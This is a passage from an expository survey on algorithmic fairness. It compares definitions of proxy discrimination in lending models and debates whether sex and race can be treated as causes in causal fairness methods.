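However, the search must include the sensitive column. In the clerks' example, a search that includes race finds salary and race, and the lender can then delete race and use salary alone. If the lender deletes race before searching, the search finds salary and postcode. Postcode is a proxy in the Federal Reserve sense because it is unrelated to the interest rate among people of the same race.

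Sharma objects that the Federal Reserve definition depends on the target, so a feature may be a proxy in one task and not in another. That dependence seems reasonable, since a business need also depends on the task. Sharma is more convincing in objecting that the definition ignores how strongly a feature reveals group membership. With enough data, a feature that reveals race almost perfectly doesn't count as a proxy if it has even slight predictive value of its own. Distance to a bank branch doesn't count either if it predicts repayment within each racial group. The definition also doesn't protect against a biased target. In the earlier example of managers who overrate men, bonuses predict ratings among men and among women, so they don't count as a proxy.

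Sharma proposes a test that doesn't use the target. It looks for the value, or range of values, of a feature at which members of a group are most concentrated. The feature is a proxy if their share there reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population. The number B says how many times more common the value must be among members of the group than among everyone else. In the lending example, π is one half. With B = 19 the threshold is 95 percent, and none of the three features is a proxy. With B = 5 it is 83 percent, so the first name and occupation are proxies but income is not. With B = 3, all three are.

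Sharma leaves the choice of B to the organisation and suggests features that people already accept, such as credit scores, as a guide. So people's judgement of what is acceptable determines the result here too. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

On the Adult census data, Sharma's results conflict with those of Salimi and colleagues, who declared marital status inadmissible and occupation admissible. With B = 19, Sharma's test doesn't flag being married, because 89 percent of married people are men and the threshold for men is 97.5 percent. It does flag one occupation, private household service, because 94 percent of the 242 people in it are women and the threshold for women is 90 percent.

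The test examines one feature at a time, so it misses features that reveal S only in combination, as in the earlier example of the two form versions. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, cover this case by defining a feature as a proxy if, in some context, its value lets someone infer the protected attribute with certainty. Once the version of the form is known, the ticked box reveals the applicant's sex, so the box is a proxy. They also find that among single applicants in the German credit data, no woman borrowed money for a car, so a car loan reveals that the applicant is a man. But because the definition requires certainty, income in the lending chain is not a proxy.

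A proxy in the data does no harm until a model uses it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes between a feature's association with a group, the model's use of that feature, and the effect on the final decisions. Proxy discrimination generally requires use as well as association. This is a reason to check the trained model as well as its list of inputs, since a model may give a listed feature no weight.

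### Whether sex and race can be causes

The causal criteria all assume that it makes sense to ask what would happen if a person's sex or race were different. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, which rules out attributes such as sex and race.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a different objection in 2020. A causal model treats sex as separable from its effects, so an analyst can change sex and leave the other mechanisms as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. For example, if being steered towards lower-paid work is part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, the arrow from sex to occupation wrongly treats part of the category as a consequence of it. It is then unclear what stays the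 same when the woman in the lending example "becomes a man". The division into direct and indirect effects also becomes unclear, because it depends on separating sex from its effects.

In *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, Cooper and Bousdira (2026) consider a case where the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and an employer denies bonuses to women. To test the decision about a woman who took the leave, an auditor would look for a man with the same record, but no such man can exist. Cooper and Bousdira instead examine the reasons that are sufficient for the decision, and call it unfair if every such reason includes a protected feature. The EU's Court of Justice also needed no comparison with a man in the 1990 *Dekker* case, where it held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since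 an employer can refuse only women for that reason.

Kenneth Bollen and Judea Pearl defend causal methods against Holland by pointing out that the moon causes tides although nobody can move it. The example doesn't address Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because the moon is clearly separate from the tides.

Another reply is to study perceived race or sex, which researchers can change. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under different names. Résumés with names common among White Americans received about 50 percent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. Such experiments measure how a decision-maker responds to a signal of race, but not how S affected a person's occupation or income years before the application. The dispute is about that earlier influence, since the blanket methods already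 leave S out of the model.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 to treat race as a bundle of components, such as skin colour, neighbourhood and dialect, some of which can change. An analyst could then ask how an applicant's score would differ if they had grown up in a different neighbourhood. This question is clearer than asking how the score would differ if the applicant were of another race, but someone has to choose the components, and the answer may leave out much of what people mean by racial discrimination.

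Legal practice gives causal methods some support. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a test for disparate treatment that asks whether a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have suffered the same fate. A court applying this test compares a real case with an imagined one, but it still has to decide which features make two people similarly situated. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could object that this choice depends on a view of what sex or race is.

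If their objection is right, an analyst can still compute Markov blankets, because these depend only on probabilities. The theorems about interventions on S, including the proofs for SeqSel and FairCFS, would lose their meaning. SFCF-RI would keep its guarantee of demographic parity in faithful data, since parity does not depend on causes. People could still declare an admissible set and require equal approval rates for men and women with the same admissible features, but they would have to defend that set without saying that sex causes some features and not others.
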